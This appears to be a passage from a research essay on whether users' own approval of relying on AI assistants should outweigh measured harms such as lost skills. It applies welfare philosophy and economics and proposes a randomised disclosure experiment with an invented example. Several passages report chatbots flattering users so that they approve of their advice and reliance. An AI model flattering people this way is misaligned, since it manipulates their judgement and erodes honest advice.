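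Researchers could more easily test whether people would still approve of flattery once they knew about it. In the experiment on real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues collected participants' ratings first and told them only at the end whether they had talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing AI. The researchers suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see the flattery. Asking for the same ratings again at that point would have shown whether participants still thought the advice was good.

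## When endorsement and outcome disagree, which should give way?

Whether a user's endorsement or the measured outcome should give way depends on why they disagree. Sometimes one of them is plainly wrong. But suppose a user learns that her chatbot flatters her and still thinks its advice is good for her, while a questionnaire shows that she has become less willing to make up with people after an argument. She now knows about the flattery, so it isn't obvious that the questionnaire result should override her judgment.

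### Six reasons for a disagreement

Users are sometimes wrong about how AI affects them. The developers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Any who endorsed the assistant because they thought it made them faster would need another reason to justify that endorsement.

Sometimes the user knows about the loss and accepts it, like an engineer at Anthropic who admitted to fading skills and no longer needed them. That engineer would already expect a low score on an unaided test.

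The test may also measure something the user doesn't need. A programmer who has forgotten the exact names of functions will do badly in a closed-book exam, but at work she can look them up in seconds, with or without AI.

The endorsement and the measurement may also cover different periods. A man can feel better after every conversation with a chatbot and still see less of his friends after a year. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how repeatedly delegating tasks erodes a trainee's skill, even though each decision to delegate may be reasonable. The trainee could approve of each decision and still be dismayed by the resulting loss of skill.

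A trial's average result may not fit a particular user. Students given a chatbot may learn less on average, even though one student who used it only to check finished answers learned more. *On Liberty* (Mill, 1859) warns that when society overrules someone in her own affairs, it relies on general presumptions, which outsiders are likely to misapply to her case even when the presumptions are right. But the student needs some reason to think she is an exception, because students who do fit the average can make the same claim.

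Finally, the assistant may have changed the standard by which she judges it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for an extreme version, in which people experience their dependence as a preference and may not want their old abilities back. This prediction is theoretical, and the nearest evidence is the UK trial in which a month with a warm AI made people more interested in AI companionship.

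Several of these disagreements are fairly easy to settle. If the test was the wrong one, it should give way. If the endorsement and the measurement are about different periods or different people, both can be right. The difficult cases are users who accept a real loss and users whose standards have changed. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about both.

### Giving the informed user the last word

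Many philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, though not on whatever she wants at the moment. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the most influential versions of this view are based on what she would want under better conditions, such as being informed about her options.

In an essay first published in 1986 and included in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, along with flawless reasoning about how to reach her ends. He calls the result A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's place. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want him to drink clear liquids.

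The difference between what A+ wants *for A* and what she wants for herself matters a lot with AI. A+ has complete knowledge and perfect reasoning, so she would have no use for a coding assistant, and her own wants would be a useless guide for a programmer with a deadline and an average memory.

This view is attractive because it is linked to what the person herself cares about. If a programmer discovered that she would not want to rely on AI once she knew all the facts, the discovery would trouble her by her own standards. Railton also gives a reason to take ordinary judgements seriously, which is that people's wants tend to adjust to experience. Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up and feels better. After this happens on a few trips, he comes to want clear liquids whenever he is ill, perhaps without understanding why. A programmer may likewise have learned something about her assistant from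 a year of daily use.

This kind of learning depends on feedback, however, and Railton expects it to be less reliable when a want leads to bad results less directly. He thinks people can live out a normal life without recognising some of their most basic interests. People get much weaker feedback from a skill that fades over two years than from drinking a glass of milk.

Mill's argument doesn't require the user to be right. He held that other people may advise and warn a person about matters that mainly concern her, and even press their advice on her, but that she is "the final judge". He thought her mistakes do less harm than letting others force on her what they consider good for her. A developer could follow Mill by telling a user that her debugging has got worse and then giving her the code she asked for, even though she may be wrong about her own good.

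Critics doubt that a fully informed version of a person could serve as a judge. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin, 1995) reviews two objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati. The first is that the informed self may care about different things than the actual person does. For example, a blunt person's informed self would need empathy to understand fully how she hurts her friends. She may lack that empathy, in which case the advice might not move her. The second is that some choices are between lives that would each make her a different person. An informed self able to appreciate both lives from the inside might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

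Both objections apply to someone deciding whether to spend the next ten years with an AI companion, but they matter much less to a programmer who wants to know whether she can still debug. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible, and that a more modest theory could require only the information a person is capable of having. Endorsement on reflection is modest in this way, because the programmer needs only her test result and a fair idea of its consequences, not a complete experience of the life she didn't lead.

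*On the limits of idealized values* questions the authority of an ideal self. It accepts that people can make mistakes in pursuing what they already value, but denies that this gives them a privileged standard to defer to, because they also have to decide who to become.

Contentment with a choice, even when well informed, also doesn't prove that the choice was the better one. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to the party either. If the absence of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible.

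A programmer could likewise end the year glad of her choice whether she spent it with an assistant or without one. Parfit's solution is to compare how strong the two preferences would be. If she would be mildly glad with the assistant and very glad without it, then working without it is better for her. This makes sense in theory, but she lives through only one of the two years, so nobody can ask her how glad she would have been after the other.

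### Letting some outcomes count whatever the user thinks

Under what Parfit calls the Objective List Theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The list might include knowledge and developing one's abilities as goods, and being deceived or manipulated as bads. If developing one's abilities is on the list, a programmer who loses a skill loses something of value even if she is perfectly content.

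Parfit tests theories based on desire with an example from John Rawls. A man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. Anyone who thinks he would be better off doing mathematics must accept that an informed preference isn't always decisive.

The obvious worry about Parfit's list of goods is who decides what goes on it. The list is also too general to settle most arguments about AI. It does not require anyone to keep a particular skill, and it has no weights for comparing one good with another. For example, a programmer who stops writing code and learns to design whole systems may have developed her abilities more than a colleague who kept coding by hand, but an unaided coding test would show only the skill she lost.

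Another argument for overriding contentment doesn't require a complete list. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 2016; first published in 1983) takes up the fable of the fox who decides that some grapes are sour because he can't reach them. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. Elster calls preferences that people have adjusted to what is possible for them adaptive preferences, and he asks why social choices should defer to them.

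A programmer who can no longer write code by hand might say she never much cared about it. She may be sincere, but her indifference is poor evidence that losing the skill was harmless, because the loss may have caused the indifference.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, applies the problem to politics. She argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and she proposes a list of central human capabilities, including many that people have historically preferred not to grant to women. Capability theories are about what people are able to do, whether or not they choose to do it. This gives a useful way to distinguish a contented programmer who never writes code by hand but could from one who couldn't. Nussbaum's list is meant for basic political principles, however. It could support an argument that schools should make sure children learn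 to write without AI, but it doesn't imply that a chatbot should refuse to draft an adult's letter.

Adapting to circumstances isn't always a defect. A musician who gives up on a concert career and comes to love teaching has adapted, and few people would discount his love of teaching. Elster's fox has a false belief about the grapes, but if he had only lost his taste for them, there would be no error to correct.

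Some people who seem to have adapted their preferences to poor options have not. A lonely man who says his AI companion is good for him may mean that it is better than spending the evening alone, and he might readily give it up for a friend. If so, he needs better options, and telling him that his judgement is distorted would be false and insulting.

The order of events can help distinguish adaptation from discovery. If the programmer found that she preferred designing software to typing it while she could still do both, her experience resembles Lonnie's with the 7-Up. If the preference appeared only after she had lost the skill, the fox is a better comparison. People misremember when their tastes changed, so researchers would need to have asked her at the time.

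### Discounting only demonstrable mistakes

Economists have tried to avoid choosing between these views. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set out a way to assess people's welfare from their choices without assuming that all of the choices are sound or consistent. A choice situation, in their terms, is a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is an "ancillary condition", something that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect the evaluation, such as the time of day or the way someone presents the options. They then define a relation *P\**:

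*x P\* y* if, roughly, the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

Only in that case do they conclude that *x* is better for her. If her choices conflict, they accept that there is no verdict.

Suppose a programmer can write a function by hand or have the assistant write it. When she plans her week on Monday, she chooses to write it by hand for practice. On Thursday, an hour before the deadline, she chooses the assistant. She doesn't always choose the same option when both are available, so *P\** ranks neither above the other.

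Bernheim and Rangel would remove a choice from the evidence if she had misunderstood her options. People do this when they overlook or forget something, forecast the consequences wrongly, or learn from experience more slowly than the available information would allow. Suppose she chose the assistant on Thursday only because she thought it was quicker, but her own time records show that it is slower for functions like this one. She expected to finish on time but had chosen the option that would make her late. Removing Thursday's choice leaves only Monday's, which implies that writing by hand is better for her. That conclusion still rests on her own choice, because the time records are used only to identify which choice to disregard.

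On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and their choices in sounder situations contradict it. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of Americans in the UK who look left before stepping into the road, when the traffic is coming from the right. Their stepping out is not evidence that they want to be hit. Mill argues similarly in *On Liberty* that if a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, others may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that he will fall, Mill would warn him and let him decide.

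Bernheim and Rangel would accept fairly simple evidence of these mistakes, such as a person's own statement that she misunderstood something, or a test of what she knows. Much of the research on AI users provides this kind of evidence. But Bernheim and Rangel would not replace a person's choices with a measure of wellbeing. In a separate paper, Bernheim argues that attempts to define welfare as measured wellbeing run into serious conceptual difficulties.

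Bernheim and Rangel's theory is about choices, while an endorsement is an opinion, so the theory has to be extended to apply here. A woman might enjoy a chatbot's flattery at night and disapprove of it on Sunday morning. Bernheim and Rangel deny that the calmer judgement should win simply because it is calmer. Choosing between her earlier choices is one more choice, made at a distance from the experience, and it can't settle whether distance improves judgement. She may get carried away at night, or she may have forgotten by Sunday how bad the nights are.

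Parfit gives a partial answer. He prefers theories that count a person's "global" preferences, which are about her life or a large part of it, over her momentary desires, because she has already taken those desires into account in forming the global preferences. That is a good reason to favour her judgement on Sunday if she remembers the nights accurately. The case for endorsement on reflection therefore depends on what the person knows when she reflects, not just on whether she is calm.

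The more serious weakness is that a user's standard can change without her making a mistake. Her taste may drift towards AI companionship while she understands her options perfectly. Bernheim and Rangel discount some of an addict's choices, but they cite neuroscience to argue that drug cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. Extending this argument to chatbots would require comparable evidence, which a user's growing fondness for them doesn't provide.

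Individual mistakes about AI are also difficult to demonstrate, because trials estimate only averages.

Even so, discounting endorsements that rest on mistakes seems the best default when an adult's reliance mainly affects herself. It doesn't require agreement on what makes a life go well, and it accepts the endorsement of the engineer who knowingly gave up a skill. Where the standard may have changed, it neither supports nor overrides the endorsement. But Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating young children's decisions as inherently suspect, so a pupil's delight in a homework chatbot should carry less weight than an engineer's delight in a coding assistant.

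### A navigator with GPS

Sharma and colleagues argue that a navigator who loses the ability to find her position by the stars and gains GPS is deskilled but not disempowered. On their account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, make her own value judgements or act on her values. With GPS, the navigator still knows where she is and can go where she wants.

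All three positions can accept her endorsement, given some assumptions. She has the last word if she knows that receivers can fail. Bernheim and Rangel would object only if she misunderstood something, for example if she assumed she could still use a sextant in an emergency. On an objective list, the lost skill might count as a small loss, but it would be odd to insist that she navigate by the stars, and she also gains time for other abilities.

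The argument is sound as long as the GPS works. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, not by her underlying capacities, so a navigator can count as fully empowered until her GPS breaks. Whether this matters depends on how likely a failure is and whether she carries a backup.

Unlike the navigator, the programmer needs some of her skill to tell whether the assistant's code is right. If she loses that part, she may come to believe that faulty software works, and her picture of reality has then become less accurate in the way Sharma and colleagues describe. Forgetting syntax, like the navigator forgetting how to steer by the stars, is less likely to have this effect.

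By the same test, losing moral skills is serious, because people need them to make their own judgements. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes work on "moral deskilling", the idea that people who defer to machines get less practice in noticing moral problems and taking responsibility. Most of this work is conceptual, so it offers more explanation of how such a loss could happen than evidence that it has. Endorsement would also be worst at detecting this loss, because people would be using the weakened judgement to assess it.

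### A doctor whose patients bear the cost

A doctor may be quite happy with AI even if she now finds fewer growths without it than she used to. The three positions are all about what is good for her, but the harm falls on her patients. However well informed she is, she can't accept a missed cancer on their behalf.

Mill also drew the line at definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to other people. He wrote that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. By this standard, a retired doctor can let her skills fade as she likes, because no patients depend on them.

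For a working doctor, the relevant measure is how all her patients do, with and without AI. Suppose that the fall in unaided detection in the Polish clinics, from 28.4% to 22.4%, was real and that AI caused all of it. If AI is on for a share *s* of examinations and the detection rate with it is *a*, patients as a whole do as well as before when

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × 22.4 = 28.4

If AI is on for half of the examinations, the rate with AI would have to reach 34.4%. If it is on for nine in ten, 29.1% would be enough. A drop in unaided skill could therefore be harmless to patients overall in one clinic and harmful in another. Even if the overall rate were good, patients examined without AI would be worse off.

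The premise is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the Polish study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. It also cites a randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) that found that this class of AI didn't improve detection. If the tool doesn't help, any skill it erodes is a loss to patients with no offsetting benefit. But it is then harder to see why doctors would come to depend on it.

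Uncertainty is not a reason to return the decision to the doctor. Her opinion is useful evidence, since she may know why detection fell, but it isn't enough to permit continued reliance on AI. Many programmers are in a position more like hers than the navigator's. A programmer checking code for a hospital is on duty in Mill's sense, unlike one who writes a game for her own amusement and risks only her own skills.

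### Regretting reliance that helps

Outcomes can also improve for people who don't endorse their reliance on AI. A student's unaided scores might improve after months with an AI tutor, yet she might wish she had never started using it. There is little evidence on such people. Many participants in *LLMs as Oracles* said they used AI more than they would like, but the study didn't measure whether the use had helped them.

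Parfit gives a cleaner example, in which someone injects you with an imaginary drug that makes you strongly want another dose every morning. You have a lifetime's supply, and neither the injection nor its effects are pleasant or painful. You carry on as before, but you always regret being addicted. If we judged your life by adding up satisfied desires, the drug would have improved it, since you now satisfy a strong desire every day. Parfit finds that implausible, and his preferred theories count the regret instead. He concedes that your reason to avoid the addiction wouldn't be very strong, because its only drawbacks are a minor inconvenience and your dislike of being addicted to anything.

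The same rule should apply to regret as to approval. If the student regrets using the tutor because she thinks she learned less, higher scores are evidence that she is mistaken. Such a mistake is quite possible, given how far the Middlebury students underrated their own test scores. But if she regrets it because she wanted to master the subject by herself, higher scores don't address her reason. A defender of objective-list theories of wellbeing might insist that the knowledge is still good for her, and she could agree but still wish she had learned it on her own.

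A flattering assistant makes users more likely to approve of their reliance, while alarming headlines and researchers' questions about "dependence" make them more likely to regret it. Mistaken approval can also do more lasting harm than mistaken regret, because someone who wrongly gives up a useful tool can pick it up again next week, while a lost skill may take months to rebuild. That is a reason to check contented users sooner, but not to overrule them on weaker evidence.

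### When the measurements conflict

So far the outcome has been a single number, but an AI assistant may save a programmer time while weakening her skills. Suppose it saves her four hours a week and lowers her score on an unaided debugging test by 10 points. The trade is worth it if she values saving an hour a week at more than 2.5 points. Researchers can measure both effects by experimenting with the assistant, but they can't learn from those experiments how many points she would give up to save an hour.

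She can set that exchange rate for her own work, and her endorsement shows how she values the trade, which no test can measure. But her endorsement doesn't help if she is wrong about the four hours. There is no trade to make when every measure points the same way, as was roughly the case for the developers who learned less about a new library with AI and, on average, saved no significant time.

The conflict is harder to resolve when other people are affected. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes cancer specialists who use AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became faster, the plans were slightly better, and the hospital could treat more patients. But staff said they were losing some of their skill at planning by hand and checking quality. When one participant said they were now 15% faster, another asked what would happen when the AI failed "and we've forgotten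 how to think". One physicist sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI.

Patients have interests on both sides of that argument, since they gain from shorter waits and better plans but would suffer if the AI failed and nobody noticed. Neither the speed a manager cites nor the staff's feelings about the tool can settle it. It would help to know how often the AI produces a bad plan and how many of those the staff still catch. Participants recalled near-misses that they hadn't previously connected with fading skills, but their recollections aren't enough to work out either number.

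## How could a study settle such a disagreement?

Researchers would need an audit to find out how many bad radiation plans get past hospital staff. An experiment is more useful when the disagreement is about what is good for the user herself, because researchers can measure how AI affects people like her, tell her the result and ask whether she has changed her mind. No single study seems to have done all of this yet, though several have done parts of it.

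### Before anyone gives up AI

Researchers would start by asking people who already rely on an AI system whether the reliance is good for them, and why. They would also ask which skills and relationships each person wants to keep. The answers need to be specific enough to check, such as "finding a bug in a colleague's code" rather than "coding", or "seeing my sister every week".

With this list, the researchers won't count a loss as evidence against a person's endorsement if she was happy to accept that loss. If she later says she never cared about a skill that has faded, they can check her claim against the list.

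Everyone would then take a test without AI, because scores earned with AI can mislead. In the puzzle experiment that varied the price of help, Wu and colleagues found that people who had used AI later placed 3.42 items correctly per minute on their own, on average 0.22 fewer than their performance with AI had suggested. An early test would also show who already had the skill. Relationships have no equivalent test, so the researchers would have to combine loneliness questionnaires with records of contact, or ask the sister.

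Each person would also predict her unaided score in six months if she keeps using AI and if she stops. The difference between the two predictions is the effect she expects AI to have on her score. Without the predictions, the researchers might mistake a loss she had knowingly accepted for one she hadn't noticed. She should make both predictions before she learns which group she is in, because someone who has just had to give up AI has a motive to believe she will be better off without it.

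### Choosing what to compare AI with

The researchers would then randomly choose half the users to stop using AI for the skill in question. If they were studying people new to a tool, they would give it to a random half instead. Either way, the groups should start out equally able on average and gain the same six months of experience.

The result also depends on what people do instead of using AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing what people retain after using AI to check whether online claims are true. There are four groups. In one, the AI gives its verdict straight away, and in another it shows the evidence and asks for the user's own judgement first. A third group practises checking claims without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated. One or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI.

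Trattner gives an invented example in which people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both get 70% of the later claims right, while people who didn't practise get 60%. Practising with AI was no better than practising alone, but it was 10 percentage points better than not practising. A programmer who would otherwise write the code herself needs the first comparison, while someone who would otherwise pay a freelancer needs the second.

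He also separates this lasting effect from the difference the tool makes while people are using it. In his example, straight after practising, people score 20 points higher with the AI than without it. That gap isn't a loss of skill, just as doing sums faster with a calculator doesn't show that a person's arithmetic has got worse.

Testing again after a delay helps rule out effects that soon pass, such as tiredness or irritation at having just lost a tool. The new questions prevent people from succeeding by remembering old answers. But Trattner warns that a test after one week can't establish effects over months, and that participants can learn from the tests themselves. Someone who debugs by hand in a monthly test is getting practice, which might protect the skill that the researchers expect to fade. To measure this effect, the researchers could randomly excuse some participants from the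 intermediate tests.

An early study that Trattner uses as an illustration shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. It randomly assigned 552 US adults to one of two versions of an AI assistant or to practice with sources, and 474 returned after a median of eight days. The result was too imprecise to show whether the two versions had different lasting effects. In the test straight after practice, AI users answered the first four questions with AI and the last four without it. Their accuracy fell by 19 points with one version and 28 with the other. Because the order was fixed, fatigue may have caused some of the fall, or practice may have hidden part of it. Randomising which questions came with AI would have avoided this problem.

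### Telling half of the participants

Once the results are in, the researchers would tell a random half of the participants what they had found. The message should give the average effect, its uncertainty and what people gained, such as hours saved. It could also include the participant's own scores, with a warning that one person's change is a noisy measure. The other half would get an equally long message about something neutral, such as how the researchers marked the tests. The researchers would then ask everyone the original endorsement question again, in the same words. The second group would learn the results at the end of the study.

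News stories, new models and the experience of taking part, among other things, can change people's opinions over six months. Showing scores to a randomly chosen subset of participants separates the effect of that information from these other influences. The researchers should make the random choice separately within the group that kept AI and the group that gave it up, because going without AI teaches people something even if they never see a score.

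Waiting for users to find out for themselves may not work. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got feedback adjusted their reliance on an assistant to how helpful it had been. Without feedback, people didn't change their reliance after repeated exposure, although their stated opinions of the assistants were somewhat sensitive to the assistants' records. That is a good reason to record what participants do after the disclosure as well as what they say.

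In the closest precedent involving AI, Maier and colleagues gave feedback to randomly chosen people in a single session of fraction problems. The feedback didn't cover AI's measured effect on those people's skill.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 programmers endorse their reliance on an AI assistant, and 600 of them say at the start that they want to stay able to debug by hand. The researchers find in the trial that using the assistant weakens this skill. They tell a random half of the programmers about this finding, then ask all 1,000 again whether they endorse their reliance.

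| | People in each half | Still endorse, not told | Still endorse, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to keep the skill | 300 | 270 (90%) | 150 (50%) |
| Don't mind losing it | 200 | 190 (95%) | 190 (95%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 460 (92%) | 340 (68%) |

Endorsement is 24 percentage points lower among people who were told. All of the difference comes from people who want to keep the skill. They make up 60% of the sample, and their endorsement is 40 points lower when they were told (0.6 × 40 = 24). With 500 people in each half, the margin of error is about 5 points.

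The 24 points are the net share of these programmers whose approval depended on not knowing the result, or about a quarter of the 92% who would otherwise have kept endorsing their reliance. All 1,000 endorsed it at the start, so if everyone had been told the result, endorsement would have fallen by 32 points and the news would have seemed to cause the whole fall. The untold half shows that 8 of those points would have been lost anyway.

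People might also withdraw their endorsement because the message sounds disapproving. But the programmers who don't mind losing the skill read the same message and didn't change their endorsement, which suggests that the others responded to its content rather than its tone. This check isn't perfect, because people who care about a skill may also be more easily embarrassed about losing it.

The predictions provide another check. If the news changed people's minds by correcting a mistake, endorsement should fall most among those who had expected no loss. If it falls just as much among those who had predicted the loss accurately, something else must have caused the drop, since they had already expected the result.

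A fall of 24 points means that the earlier approval of 24% of programmers can no longer count in favour of their reliance, because it rested on a mistake they now reject. It doesn't mean that the assistant is bad for them or that they ought to stop using it. Some might approve of their reliance again if they debugged by hand every Friday.

The 340 informed programmers (68%) who still endorse their reliance fall into two groups. 190 never minded losing the skill, so the result gave them no reason to change their minds. The other 150 wanted to keep it, know that the assistant weakens it and approve anyway. They may think the time saved is worth the loss, but they may also doubt that the average effect applies to them, or have stopped wanting the skill when they heard they were losing it.

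To help separate these explanations, the researchers could ask participants to state the result in their own words, then ask whether they think it is true of them and whether they still want to keep the skill. If many of the 150 no longer want it, while few people in the half who weren't told the result have changed their minds, learning the result probably changed what they wanted. If they understand the result, believe it applies to them and still want the skill, they have accepted a real trade-off. In that case, their answer is about as close to endorsement on reflection as a questionnaire can get, at least for this one skill, though they might answer differently if they learned that the assistant was also making them lonelier.

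### Facebook users who stayed away

The best-known precedent for the withdrawal step comes from social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They also asked users, before and after the break, how much money they would accept to stay off Facebook.

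People who had stayed off Facebook afterwards valued it less and used it much less. Their wellbeing had improved, and they had spent more time both with family and friends and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news but were less politically polarised.

Someone might demand a lot of money to stay off Facebook even if she thinks it is bad for her, so the price she would accept is not quite a measure of endorsement. The lower valuations could mean that people found they missed Facebook less than they had expected, or that four weeks away had weakened a habit. The experiment shows that going without a product can change how much people value it, but not what they would have thought if someone had told them the results instead.

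Its mixed results also show how much users' views could depend on which findings researchers disclose. Users might turn against Facebook if they heard only about the gain in wellbeing, or defend it if they heard only about the loss of news knowledge. Researchers would have to disclose both findings to inform users accurately.

### Physics students who felt they learned less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) provides a precedent for comparing people's beliefs with test results and then telling them the results. The experiment involved 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In one class, students listened to a fluent lecture in which the instructor solved the problems. In the other, they tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the same solutions. The researchers randomly divided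 the students into two groups, which swapped methods for a second topic.

After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. After active teaching, they scored 0.46 SD higher on the test than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. In interviews, 15 of 17 students said the active classes were disjointed compared with the lectures. Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the effort of working things out for a sign of poor learning. The experiment did not involve AI, but Kobler and colleagues worry about a similar mistake with AI tutors.

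The researchers showed the results to the 17 students they interviewed, and 14 said seeing them would change how they studied. Early in the semester, an instructor in a separate course gave a 20-minute talk on active learning that covered the mismatch between students' feelings and their test scores. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt more positive about the effectiveness of active learning, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it.

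This is encouraging, but no randomly chosen group went without the talk. The students also had a semester of active classes, which might have won them over anyway. Deslauriers said in an article from Harvard that overall course evaluations had gone up in every course the university had moved to active learning. Students who have just heard a professor explain why a method works may also give the answer they think the professor wants.

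*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in an observational study, where 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in the randomised trial in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more from active teaching. The paper suggests that medical students may judge their own learning better because they have had more education. Deslauriers and colleagues also found that feelings matched test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics. A study of AI users should therefore measure how accurately its participants judge their own learning, rather than assume they make the physics students' mistake.

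### Participants who say the right thing, or leave

AI users who have just read that their skills are fading can probably guess what the researchers expect them to say. It helps to keep answers anonymous and to have an organisation with no stake in the result ask the questions. Researchers could also offer people real money to give up AI for another month, or offer them free practice sessions, and check logs to see whether those who withdrew their endorsement then used AI less. But someone may sincerely regret relying on AI and still use it because she has the same deadlines to meet.

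Dropout could hide much of the effect. In the invented example, 160 of the 500 informed programmers no longer endorse their reliance. If half of those 160 were annoyed by the disclosure and left before the last question, 340 of the remaining 420 programmers, or 81%, would endorse their reliance. The fall would then look like 11 points instead of 24. Researchers can largely avoid this by asking the question in the same session as the disclosure.

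Keeping people in the study during the months before that is harder. If more people leave one group than the other, as happened in the AI deactivation experiment, the estimated effect on skill may be wrong, and so may the "accurate information" that participants receive. Trattner recommends estimating the effect for everyone originally assigned, including those who left, and reporting how the result changes under different assumptions about those who left. If researchers expect 80% of people to return, they can recruit 25% more than they need, but this doesn't correct for differences between those who stay and those who leave.

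### When giving up AI hurts at first

A programmer's first week without her AI assistant may be miserable, because she has to relearn old routines while her work piles up. If researchers tested her then, they might overestimate how much AI was helping her. The benefits of giving up AI may also take time to appear. In the deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in how competent and autonomous the two groups felt when the ban ended, but two weeks later the people who had given up AI felt more competent and autonomous than the other group.

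Researchers could test people several times and report the early difficulties separately, since they are a real drawback of stopping. A longer break would give skills more time to recover, but fewer people would agree to it and more would break the rules. METR had trouble persuading developers to do even half of their tasks without AI. Asking people to give up AI for one skill, or on certain days, would probably keep more people in the study but make the difference between the groups smaller.

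### New models and fewer non-users

The model used in a six-month trial may be replaced before the trial ends. Trattner advises researchers to specify whether participants use a live model, stored answers or a scripted assistant, and to archive the versions where they can. Stored answers keep the assistant constant, but by the end of the trial nobody may want to use that assistant. A trial with a live model stays realistic but measures the average effect of several assistants.

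This also affects how participants respond to the disclosure. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down, but within a year newer tools had probably reversed the result. A participant who is told about a result from an old model can reasonably reply that hers is better. That reply is weaker when the result is about her unaided skill, because a better assistant might leave her with even less to practise.

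People who don't use AI are getting harder to find, and those who still avoid it may be unusual in other ways. Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments in which existing users stop using it will therefore become more important.

But a trial that asks people to stop using AI can miss harm that has already happened. Suppose AI has weakened programmers' debugging skills, and three months without it is too short for those skills to return. The people who stopped would then score as badly as those who carried on, and the trial would show no effect. To detect the loss, researchers would have to begin earlier. For example, a company could randomly assign new trainees to receive an assistant in either their first month or their seventh.
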